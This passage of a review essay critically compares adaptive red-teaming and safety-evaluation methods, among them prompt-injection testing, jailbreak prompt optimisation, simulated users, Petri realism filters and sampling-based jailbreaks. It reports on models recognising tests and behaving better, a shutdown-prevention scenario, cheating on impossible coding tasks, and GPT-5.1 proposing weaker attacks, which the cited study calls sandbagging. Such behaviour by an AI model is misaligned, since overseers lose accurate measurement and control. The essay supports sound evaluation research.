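Wang and colleagues annotated 100 randomly chosen test cases per document by hand and agreed with the judge on 88% to 91% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.77 and 0.81. The annotators were the authors themselves, according to their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The results aren't broken down by round, so they don't show whether the judge became less reliable as the questions became harder. Reviewers who apply a question's own criteria will also agree with the judge when those criteria are too strict.

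The study also includes a run without the analyst, which is close to a non-adaptive control and had a safety rate of 48.60%. The paper doesn't state the budget for that run, so the two versions may not have had the same number of tests. The figure also matches 104 out of 214, which suggests that it is an overall rate for the EU AI Act. If so, it isn't comparable with GPT-5's 36.36%, which is a last-round rate.

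Wang and colleagues also compared AgenticEval with three published attack methods, AutoDAN, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, all starting from the same base questions. They write that AgenticEval consistently gave lower safety rates, but across the 33 combinations of model and document, it had the lowest rate in 15 and tied for lowest in 7. In the other 11, at least one of the other methods gave a lower rate. Many of these differences amount to one or two questions. PAIR also rewrites its prompts repeatedly in response to the target, so outperforming it would not show that adaptive tests outperform a fixed set.

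The study has no constant rubric. That would have been fairly cheap to add, since the answers already existed and only needed judging again.

A made-up example shows how the missing controls would work. Suppose a chatbot passes 80% of the tests in the first round and 40% in the last. The evaluators ask the generator for a fresh batch with the same number of hard questions, in the same formats, but don't show it any results. The chatbot passes 60% of these, so half of the 40-point fall was not caused by the generator reading results. The evaluators then judge both batches by the first round's criteria. The fresh batch stays at 60% and the adapted batch rises from 40% to 50%, so adaptation now accounts for 10 of the original 40 points. Finally, a person should read a sample from each batch, without knowing which is which, to check that the judge was equally reliable on both.

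To keep the budgets equal, the fresh batch should also get extra tests to make up for the compute the analyst uses. The reader should check the questions as well as the answers. *SSP-Bench* points out that unconstrained generation can drift outside the area the evaluation is supposed to cover, which makes comparison with the original set invalid.

### Comparisons with the feedback switched off

The studies that remove or replace the feedback mostly favour adaptation, though few of them are about safety.

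*VeriGrey* (2026) tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model rewrites the injected prompts, and the record of which tools the agent called serves as feedback. Without this feedback, the attack success rate dropped by between 9 and 22 points, from 88% to 79% in the smallest case and from about 43% to 22% in the largest. The feedback mattered most on hard tasks, where the agent has to take more steps before the attack succeeds. However, the version without feedback rewrites each promising prompt only once, so the two versions may not have run the same number of tests.

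*Mastermind* (2026) has a cleaner control but measures capability instead of safety. Its agents try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. On 200 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 77.0% when each attempt drew on feedback from earlier ones and 63.0% with the same number of independent attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 53.0% and 42.5%. Gains from independent attempts levelled off because the agents increasingly returned to similar hypotheses. The same number of attempts may not use equal compute, because an agent that reads its own history processes more text.

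Feedback doesn't always help this much. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes rules for planning tasks, and a checking program reports the errors. On randomly generated grids, this feedback raised the share of test cases solved by about 14 percentage points compared with starting afresh each time under the same limits. On another group of tasks, starting afresh produced most of the full method's improvement over the first attempt. The paper also cites earlier work in which sampling again did as well as feeding back errors, at matched budgets.

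Feedback may be most useful when fresh attempts keep failing in the same way, which would make adaptation more valuable against well-defended targets than weak ones. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) is consistent with this. Its prompts failed as first written, so the researchers had to refine them with PAIR. They did this for practical reasons and didn't test how many fresh prompts would have achieved the same result.

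In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) kept both the questions and the rubric constant, which AgenticEval did not. They used prompt optimisers, which normally improve prompts for ordinary tasks, to rewrite the target's system prompt so that GPT-5.1 would rate the target's answers as more dangerous on a scale from 0 to 1. With the most effective of three optimisers, the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on Qwen 3 8B, from 0.05 to 0.35 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

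Harder questions or stricter criteria can't explain these increases. But the study compares one plain system prompt with the best result of a search, and it has no run in which the software wrote the same number of system prompts without seeing the scores. GPT-5.1 also both guided the search and scored the outcome. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the scores, but 25 answers are too few to compare GPT-5.1's accuracy as a judge before and after optimisation.

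In *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), language models write cybersecurity puzzles and a program checks the solutions, which largely removes the judge from the final score. Language models still read the failed attempts and summarise them for the next round. The average score of the eight models tested was 11.8% lower in the second round than in the first, although the same three models wrote the puzzles and the settings for the solving models did not change. Models solved a puzzle in all three attempts in 15 of 144 model-puzzle pairings (10.42%) in the first round and 9 of 144 (6.25%) in the second.

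All eight models did worse on the 18 new puzzles, but their results aren't independent confirmations because they all attempted the same puzzles. Those puzzles could have been harder by chance, or because the generator was asked to make them harder. A second batch of 18 written without feedback would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Who should read the failures

In AgenticEval, the analyst is a separate model that receives only what the pipeline passes to it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which the target explains why an attack on it failed. The targets were agents that use software tools. A program checked the state of the simulated system to determine whether the attack had succeeded, so the standard for success was the same across all versions of the loop.

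When a separate session explained why an attack failed and wrote the next attempt, the attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. The rate rose to 63.2% when the target's own session explained the failure and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt, but fell to 46.2% when the target's session did both. Each comparison used the same model in every role, so the gaps don't come from one role having a more capable model.

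The target's session seems to explain failures better because it still holds the whole history, including instructions, tool results and sometimes the model's reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered later success by 6 to 17 points. Developers can often give testers this information, but outside attackers usually can't get it, so a success rate reached this way may overstate how often an outsider would succeed.

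Much of the target model's poor performance at writing attacks comes from refusals. On one agent framework, GPT-5.1 refused almost no tasks until it had to write the attacks itself, when it refused 84% of them. On another framework, it refused only 3.6% of the time, yet the success rate for direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. There, it apparently proposed weaker attacks than its own diagnosis called for. Kang and colleagues call this sandbagging but make no claim about whether the model intended it.

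This complicates any loop that uses one model for several roles. If the generator starts to refuse or writes weak tests, the target's measured safety goes up even though the target hasn't changed. None of the three versions is a non-adaptive baseline, so the study shows how to divide the work in an adaptive loop but not how much the loop gains over attempts that don't use past results.

### Loops that get stuck

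A language model that rewrites its last test may make only cosmetic changes. It might change the waiter in the spoon test to a head waiter and then to a retired head waiter, and stop finding anything new.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GuardVal*, added a way of detecting this. One attacking model plays four roles. The translator turns a safety principle into a prompt, the generator builds a scenario around it, and the evaluator reads the target's answer and suggests changes. The fourth role, the optimiser, compares the attacker's successive outputs:

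gₜ = ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖

Rₜ is the attacker's output in round t, and gₜ measures how much it differs from the previous output. The optimiser averages these differences over a sliding window of several rounds, because one small change doesn't mean the search is stuck. If the differences were 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the three-round average would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The optimiser would then revise the evaluator's feedback to push the generator in a new direction. The idea comes from Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, which keeps running averages of recent gradients. GuardVal uses the change in the text in place of the gradient.

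The measure's weakness is that it tracks how much the output changes, not whether the new test looks for a different kind of failure. Moving the spoon from a restaurant to a wedding could change most of the words but still test deference to a waiter, while a one-word edit might be the one that works. STELLAR-D partly avoids this by comparing each new prompt with its whole archive of failures.

GuardVal writes each test for the model being tested and stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, so the number of tries varies from result to result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results like these don't show which of two models is more robust. They propose a measure that accounts for how well a model attacks and how well it defends.

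AlphaPetri, a small pilot project, uses language-model rewriting and an evolutionary search to evolve the seed instructions that people normally write for Petri. Petri runs each candidate, and the search keeps those with high scores, adding points for behaviours that few other seeds have triggered. AlphaPetri also records which kinds of rewriting have worked and adds a short summary to the next request for seeds. When progress stalls, it generates more seeds at random.

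Its developers report that its evolved seeds perform as well as human-written ones. On the target model Kimi K2, 4 of 15 evolved seeds scored at least 7 out of 10 for deception, compared with 5 of 15 from Petri's original set. These samples are too small to show that the two sets perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 39 percentage points in favour of the human seeds to 26 in favour of the evolved ones.

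It is also unclear whether the successes were cases of unprompted deception of the user, which the score is supposed to measure. In the example seeds that the developers published, the user asks for documents that would mislead regulators or a company's board. A target that complies has done something wrong, but the user asked for it. The same model, MiniMax M2, served as the judge and as one of the seed writers, and the pilot reports no human check that would settle what the successes were.

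### An earlier loop that changed both models

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that researchers at Meta built in 2023 to retrain the generator and the target together. Both began as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. People wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts, roughly 1,700 of them for training.

In each round, the generator received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the target's answers for safety. The prompts that drew unsafe answers, each paired with the older prompt it came from, became training examples for the generator. The target trained on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. This was supervised training on selected examples, whereas some later generators are trained with reinforcement learning.

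After four rounds, the target's violation rate was up to 84.7% lower than that of a baseline with little safety training. Ge and colleagues measured this on fixed sets of prompts, including 752 that people had written for evaluation and 2,312 from a public Anthropic dataset, rather than on the generator's latest prompts. If they had reported the generator's success rate instead, a fall could have meant either a safer target or a weaker generator. The generator showed signs of weakening by the last round, when the target's safety barely changed and the team had to draw several answers per prompt to get enough training data.

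Some doubt remains even with the fixed prompts, because the same reward model chose the training data and scored the automatic evaluation. The target could have learned to score well with that model without becoming safer. Ge and colleagues therefore also had human annotators flag harmful answers, to validate the main results.

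## Changing the simulated user and the course of the conversation

Loops such as AgenticEval's change what the user asks. A pipeline can also keep the request the same and change who makes it and how that person reacts. For example, a chatbot might correct a wine merchant who accepts the answer at once, but give in to one who asks the same question, insists three times and takes offence.

### A fixed cast of users

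The simplest approach is to define the simulated users in advance. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), a tool built at Microsoft, starts from a description of the application and a policy on what counts as harmful. A language model uses both to write opening requests. Another model, Mistral 7B, then plays the user, reading each reply and trying to get the chatbot to break the policy. Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism) can each be high or low, which gives 32 personas. The simulated users adapt within a conversation, but nothing carries over to the next one.

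Jindal and colleagues ran 900 conversation openings on each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. The judge found at least one harmful turn in 11.0% of conversations with a plain chatbot, 6.3% with a medical assistant and 3.6% with a financial one. All three used the same models, so a failure rate measured on a plain chatbot may not hold for a product built on the same model.

The failure rate also rose with the maximum length of the conversation, from 5.7% at five turns to 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven. Jindal and colleagues conclude that safety declines as conversations get longer, but the increase is about what one would expect if the models were as safe in later turns as in earlier ones. One harmful turn is enough to fail a conversation, so extra turns raise the failure rate just as extra draws raise an any-of-K rate. The five-turn figure implies a risk of about 1.2% per turn,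 and the same risk in every turn would give 6.8% at six turns and 7.9% at seven.

The simulated user's personality made a modest difference. Extraverted users drew harmful replies in 7.5% of conversations and introverted ones in 5.9%, while neuroticism had almost no effect. The persona high in all five traits reached 13.3%, about twice the average. But each of the 32 personas got only about 28 of the 900 openings, so part of that difference may come from the openings. Giving every persona the same openings would have separated the effect of personality from the effect of the openings.

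Evaluators can also design simulated users for one setting. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Do No Harm*, based simulated counselling clients on collections of counselling dialogues and let each client adapt to the target's replies. The clients drew more unsafe replies than four existing multi-turn methods on all eight target models. The difference was largest for misplaced sympathy, where the target affirms something harmful in order to be supportive (44%, against 25% for the best alternative). The clients did not draw more plainly harmful content than every other method (27%, against 29% for one of them). The realistic clients seem to have helped most with finding failures specific to counselling, which the other methods were not designed to find.

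### Training a model to steer the conversation

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed multi-turn tests with a test generator that learns from the target's replies. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write the user's next one or two messages. An automatic score of the target's reply serves as the reward.

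They tried this on three tasks, in which the generator had to make the target withdraw a correct answer, ignore a preference the user had stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), or produce a specified harmful text. After a few thousand queries to each target, the average success rates over five targets were 45%, 19% and 77%, respectively. These averages use the better result from the one-message and two-message versions for each target.

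Published fixed tests existed for two of the tasks:

| Success rate (%) | Withdraws a correct answer: fixed tests | Withdraws a correct answer: trained generator | Ignores a preference: fixed tests | Ignores a preference: trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
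| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 16.2 |

Huang and colleagues write that fixed tests find few or no failures, which is true for four of the five models on the first task. On the second task, the fixed tests did better on three models and had the higher average, 25% to 19%. Neither lead is certain, because that task had only 20 test cases and each is worth five percentage points.

The study has a useful control that many others lack. The same small model, given the same instructions but no training, made the targets withdraw a correct answer only 1% to 3% of the time, so nearly all of the trained generator's success on that task came from feedback. However, the success rates do not count the queries used for training. With 5,000 queries, an untrained generator that succeeds 2.7% of the time would find about 135 failures. The trained generator would probably still find more, but its advantage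 would be smaller than the success rates suggest.

Huang and colleagues also trained the generator on the same 73 opening questions they used to test it. Memorising the questions can't explain all of its success, because training on a single question still gave a success rate of about 30% on Mistral across the whole set.

Like plain evolutionary search, the trained generator found more failures but produced less varied tests. Against Llama 3.1, every one-message test on the first task told the model that it was wrong and must acknowledge its mistake. The reward for this task was the probability that the target would use a phrase such as "I made a mistake", so the generator had learned to request the rewarded words. In one published example about the speed of binary search, the target used the phrase and then repeated its original answer with some confused qualifications.

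Longer conversations did not always help. When the goal was a harmful text, the two-message version succeeded 17.6% of the time on Llama 3.1, compared with 59.5% for the one-message version. Huang and colleagues suspect that more turns make it harder to determine during training which message was responsible for the result.

### TIPER: evolving the user

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPER, a method that evolves the simulated user's persona, a written instruction on how the user behaves. It tests agents that complete tasks by talking to a user and, in many of the tasks, operating software. A persona mentions no particular order, date or item, so the same one works on any task in its domain.

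The aim is to find the persona p that maximises

R(p) = average over tasks i of [Jᵢ(p₀) − Jᵢ(p)], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Jᵢ(p) is the agent's expected score on task i with persona p, counting only conversations in which the user kept the task intact. The benchmark's ordinary user is p₀, ρ(p) is the share of conversations that stay intact, and ε is the tolerance for broken ones. The search approximates this aim as follows:

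1. The program picks a persona, beginning with the ordinary user, and runs it on about ten tasks with GPT-5.4 as the user.
2. Another model, GPT-5.5, reads the conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the persona to exploit it.
3. Automatic checks reject a persona that is unclear, tied to one task or nearly the same as an earlier one.
4. The new persona must lower the agent's score on the same ten tasks. If it does, the program runs it on a separate set of 20 to 30 tasks and rejects it if the user broke the task in more than 5% of the failed conversations.
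5. The program drops any persona that another one matches or beats on every task, and keeps at most three. The loop then returns to step 1, for 15 generations in all.
6. The persona with the lowest average score goes on to a final test of 40 to 57 tasks that played no part in the search, with three attempts at each.

One evolved customer thought in "tiny service tickets" and dealt with one item at a time. This customer wanted a different laptop, a new delivery address for the laptop order and a different watch. The agent gathered all three requests and then wrongly decided that the shop's rules allowed only one change to the laptop order. The same agent made all the changes for the ordinary user, who mentioned everything earlier.

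These are the results for GPT-5.4 as the agent:

| Domain | Score with ordinary user (%) | Score with evolved user (%) | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 81.5 | 56.2 | 25.3 (12.3 to 38.9) |
| Banking | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.8 (−8.2 to 19.9) |
| Retail | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 (−5.6 to 19.8) |
| Airline | 86.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 (−7.2 to 27.8) |
| Maths | 89.9 | 56.2 | 33.7 (21.1 to 46.1) |
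| Database | 65.2 | 50.4 | 14.8 (4.3 to 25.5) |
| Actions | 52.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 (5.2 to 20.7) |
| Programming | 44.6 | 27.2 | 17.4 (7.0 to 28.6) |
| Delivery | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 (15.0 to 35.0) |
| In-store services | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 (0.0 to 20.8) |
| Travel booking | 51.7 | 34.2 | 17.5 (6.7 to 28.3) |
| Cross-domain | 54.2 | 34.2 | 20.0 (6.7 to 32.5) |

The median drop is 16.1 points. The intervals for banking, retail and airline include zero, and the one for in-store services just reaches it. Xie and colleagues also repeated the search for seven agents in four domains. The score fell in all 28 cases, by a median of 22.9 points, though eight of the 28 intervals include zero. Chance could explain some of the small drops but not the overall pattern.

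To test whether the search itself was worthwhile, they compared it with four fixed kinds of difficult user, such as an emotional user and one who goes off topic. They also compared it with PPol, an existing persona search that they adapted to have the same aim and search budget. TIPER produced the largest drop in all eight comparisons, beating the next best method by 1 to 15 points, with a median of 7.5.

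This is good evidence that evolved users are harder on agents than a few standard difficult users. It is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from reading the results, because TIPER also selects the most damaging of many personas, while each fixed user is a single attempt. None of the baselines selects the most damaging from an equal number of personas written without looking at any results.

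TIPER tests robustness more than safety. The failures it finds are mostly unfinished or incorrect work, such as an order left unchanged or code that doesn't pass its tests, rather than harmful behaviour. An evaluator could replace the task score with a safety judge and keep the rest of the loop. The search could then exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas the hidden unit tests that score the programming tasks are much harder to exploit.

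### When the user breaks the task

Any search that rewards agent failure will favour simulated users who make success impossible. Even a perfect agent can fail if the customer gives the wrong order number or hangs up halfway through. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark that simulated confused, impatient, sceptical and incoherent users. In 244 of them (28%), the simulated user made an error that undermined the task, most often by contradicting its own instructions.

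TIPER did much better, with the judges finding such errors in at most 2.5% of its failed conversations in any setting of the comparison with other methods. In the final test, two judges read every conversation, and Xie and colleagues excluded from the scores any that either judge objected to. Two people then independently read 150 failed conversations that the judges had accepted, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. These reviewers upheld 148 of the failures and found a specific mistake by the agent in 143. This suggests that the judges accepted few broken tasks, at least in the five domains sampled. The reviewers didn't read the rejected conversations, so the audit doesn't show how many valid failures the judges wrongly excluded.

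An "intact" result from the integrity check establishes that the user didn't lie or obstruct the agent, but not that the agent let the user down. In one programming task, the user wanted a function that describes the weather. The agent asked about units, thresholds and wording in one message, and the user replied that the units weren't specified and that they just wanted "a simple phrase". The agent chose reasonable thresholds, but it failed the hidden tests, which required particular ones. Xie and colleagues count this as the agent's failure because it could have asked again. That is defensible, but a real customer who gave the same answers might have been happy with the code.

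In telecom support, removing the integrity check shrank the drop for GPT-5.4 from 25.3 points to 10.5, even though the check limits what the search can do. Xie and colleagues suggest that a search does badly in the final test if it relies on tricks that break particular tasks, because those tricks don't carry over to new ones. This makes sense, but their intervals cover variation between tasks and not between repeated searches, so luck in the searches could explain some of the gap.

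A simulated user can also be unrealistic even when the task stays intact. Xie and colleagues scored the simulated users on an index of similarity to human users in two domains. The evolved users scored 73.1 for airlines and 74.3 for retail, slightly above the ordinary simulated user (67.5 and 72.0) and well below real people (90.7 and 92.5). In retail, a fixed user who writes in fragments scored 79.6, higher than the evolved users. The index doesn't measure how common such customers are, which an evaluator would need to know before using the drop to estimate an expected failure rate.

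### The model that plays the user

Two models can play the same persona very differently. In the Bloom experiment on peppy targets, the gap between instructed and ordinary targets was about 1 point with GPT-5 as the user and about 6 with other models. Claude Opus 4.1 separated the two kinds of target best across the three planted traits that Gupta and colleagues tried. But they found GPT-5 better at simulating technical environments such as coding, so no single model is the best choice for every test.

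TIPER's results also depend on which model plays the user. Xie and colleagues had other models perform the personas that the search had found with GPT-5.4 as the user. In telecom support, the drop shrank from 25.3 points to 4.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5. In delivery, it shrank from 25.0 to 12.5 and 5.8, respectively. They did not measure how faithfully each model followed the persona, so the smaller drops may mean that the other models followed it poorly. The search may also have found quirks in GPT-5.4's performance that the written persona doesn't capture. In either case, the drop depends on both the persona and the model performing it, so an evaluator should replay the final personas with a second model before attributing the result to the kind of user they describe. This takes relatively little compute because it doesn't require another search.

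### Users who give the test away

If a target detects that the user is simulated, it may behave better than it would with a real one. Petri 2.0 therefore has a realism filter. A separate model checks each of the auditor's moves before it reaches the target and sends implausible-looking ones back for a rewrite.

The filter has to leave some clues that the scenario is a test. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as an unbelievable user or tool results that contradict each other, from clues in the task. A scenario that gives the target unusual authority or secret information may look like a test, but removing those elements would remove what the test is meant to examine.

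Across recent Claude models, the filter alone reduced the targets' awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the seed instructions reduced it by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures cover only suspicions that the targets stated. The changes also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among routine material, so a lower failure count after such changes can mean that the test has become weaker.

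According to Meridian Labs, the filter is now off by default in Petri. When it is on, the auditor's output must reach a minimum realism score, which is 0.6 by default. Anyone comparing two Petri results should check that both used the same filter settings.

A target may also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on the target mentioning its suspicion. A judge reads a test transcript next to a real one and tries to identify the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so it would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

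In 50 tests of whether a coding agent would cheat on an impossible task, default Petri had a win rate of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with raised the win rate to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the rate of cheating. The same resources left the win rate near zero on a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown, because the scenario itself was recognizable as a test. Rewriting that scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources raised it to 19.3%.

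The measure depends on the judge model and the real conversations it is given. Kissane and colleagues used sets of only 25 to 30 real transcripts. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other, and it tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A loop that maximises this judge's realism score could therefore avoid harmful requests, even ones that real users have made.

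### Optimising for realism

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop into Petri. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four candidate moves. A copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four chosen versions go through a knockout tournament, and the winner is sent to the target.

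The realism win rate rose on all four targets: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10% to 26%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (14% to 23%), Claude Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%). Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code, which supplies genuine system prompts and tool definitions. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the win rates of the other four targets stayed at 3% or below.

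With more realistic tests, the score for concerning behaviour rose on three targets and fell on GPT-5.5. The transcripts suggest that it rose because the refined users were less blunt and built up to their requests gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused them when the user stated them openly. GPT-5.5's score appears to have fallen because its failures had come largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The realistic scenarios rarely provoked these steps because they put less pressure on the target and left it someone to turn to.

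Making tests more realistic uses compute that could otherwise go towards finding failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared tests refined for realism with longer ordinary tests that used about the same amount of compute. The longer tests had rollback and ran for up to 235 turns instead of 30. On all three targets they tried, the worst branch of the longer tests showed more concerning behaviour than the refined tests did, but was much less realistic. They recommend the longer tests for eliciting as much misbehaviour as possible, and the refined tests for evaluators who worry that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

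The refined tests also drifted from the seed instruction for all four targets, and drifted furthest for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the aim of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as critic, the tests returned to their subject. Realism still improved among the tests that hadn't drifted, so drift can't explain all of the gains.

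A realism score can be overfitted. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the most realistic branch of the longer tests using one set of real conversations and scored it against another. Its win rate on Sonnet 4.6 was 18%, compared with 28% for the refined tests on the same scenarios. Holding back conversations prevents the selection from favouring branches that happen to compare well with a particular set, but it doesn't correct for bias in the judge. In the refined tests, the target model supplied the criticism, chose the winners and judged the final win rate, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases about what real use looks like. Better evidence is that the targets also voiced less suspicion during the tests, according to two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The change was unclear for GPT-5.5, which had rarely voiced any.

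## Changing the temperature, top-p and number of samples

A pipeline can also keep every prompt and persona the same and change only how the target's replies are sampled. A wine merchant could ask the chatbot about the spoon fifty times in the same words, and the chatbot might agree in two of its replies. Sampling more replies, or making them more random, can therefore expose a failure without a new test. This is one of the easiest changes to make, but readers can easily misinterpret the resulting numbers.

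### What the settings do

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between tokens' probabilities, and lowering it widens them, so at a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

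Suppose the chatbot has four possible first words when the merchant asks whether the spoon works:

| First word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 83% | 60% | 43% |
| Actually | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| Yes | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Many | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. With top-k at 2, the chatbot must start with "No" or "Actually". Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 with top-p at 0.8, it keeps only "No" and "Actually", which together make up 85%, so the chatbot can never start with "Yes". Raising top-p to 0.9 makes "Yes" possible again. If the software applies temperature before top-p, raising the temperature to 2 also makes "Yes" possible, because "No" and "Actually" then make up only about 70%.

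A higher temperature can make a failure more or less likely. If "Yes" had been the most likely first word, raising the temperature would have made the chatbot agree less often.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical replies. Chouldechova and colleagues set top-k to 1, which should make decoding greedy, and still got slightly different texts from the same prompt. They suspect the differences came from rounding and the way the software split the model across several processors.

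### Settings of the target, the generator and the judge

The target's settings are part of what the evaluators are testing, and different models have different defaults. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models, mostly at their developers' defaults. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models ran at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, while the full R1 ran at temperature 1. QwQ and Sky-T1 ran at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. Using the defaults shows how the models behave as people normally run them, but differences between models may then come partly from their settings.

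The generator's settings affect how varied the test prompts are. If an evaluator raises the generator's temperature and failures rise, the new prompts caused the increase, because the target's chance of failing any given prompt hasn't changed.

Evaluators often run the judge at temperature 0 so that it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same reply. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. A judge at a higher temperature might flag a borderline reply 20% of the time. If the pipeline asked for five verdicts and kept the worst, it would flag that reply 67% of the time.

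Most of the research concerns the target's settings.

### One success in 392 draws

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and colleagues argued for varying these settings. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves a harmful prompt unchanged and tries many combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for a rival attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the prompt.

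Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things. For each prompt, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and a classifier judged whether it succeeded. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then drew a single response at one fixed setting. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response did.

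A fairer comparison would give GCG 392 attempts too, for example by testing 392 of the strings it produced during its search. Without that, the two figures don't show which method works better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses per prompt at every setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original study had stopped at 1.0. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

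They conclude that the high success rate came from combining very random settings with many draws, not from the settings alone. That seems right for the 13B model's failure rate per response. But temperature still matters to an evaluator who wants to know which prompts can produce a failure, since 49 draws per prompt exposed more of these prompts at a higher temperature.

### Why one rate rises and the other doesn't

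The two chatbots with one-shot rates of 20% on the spoon tests had different any-of-5 rates because one had the same risk on every test and the other always failed the same two. With 49 draws, the gap is almost as wide as it can be. The any-of-49 rate is still 0.2 if a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, but it is more than 0.9999 if every prompt fails a fifth of the time.

These are the two extremes. A one-shot rate of 0.2 is compatible with any expected any-of-49 rate between them.

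Spreading failures slightly more evenly across prompts can greatly raise the any-of-49 rate. If 18% of the prompts always fail and each of the others fails about 2.4% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 0.2, but the any-of-49 rate is 0.76. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar shift when they raised the temperature. Many prompts became less likely to fail, while others went from almost no chance of failing to a small one.

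Models also differ in how their failures are spread across requests. Jiang and colleagues drew five responses to each of 60 harmful requests. The one-shot failure rate was 52% for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and 47% for Sky-T1. When a request counted as a failure if any of its five responses failed, the rates were 82% and 67%, so the gap between the models grew from 5 points to 15.

An attack that gets many attempts should have to outperform repeated sampling of the unaltered prompt. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods, counting a prompt as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, and most were below 0.6. Their baseline used one response to each unaltered prompt and scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each unaltered prompt at temperature 2.0 and got a success rate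 of 0.83.

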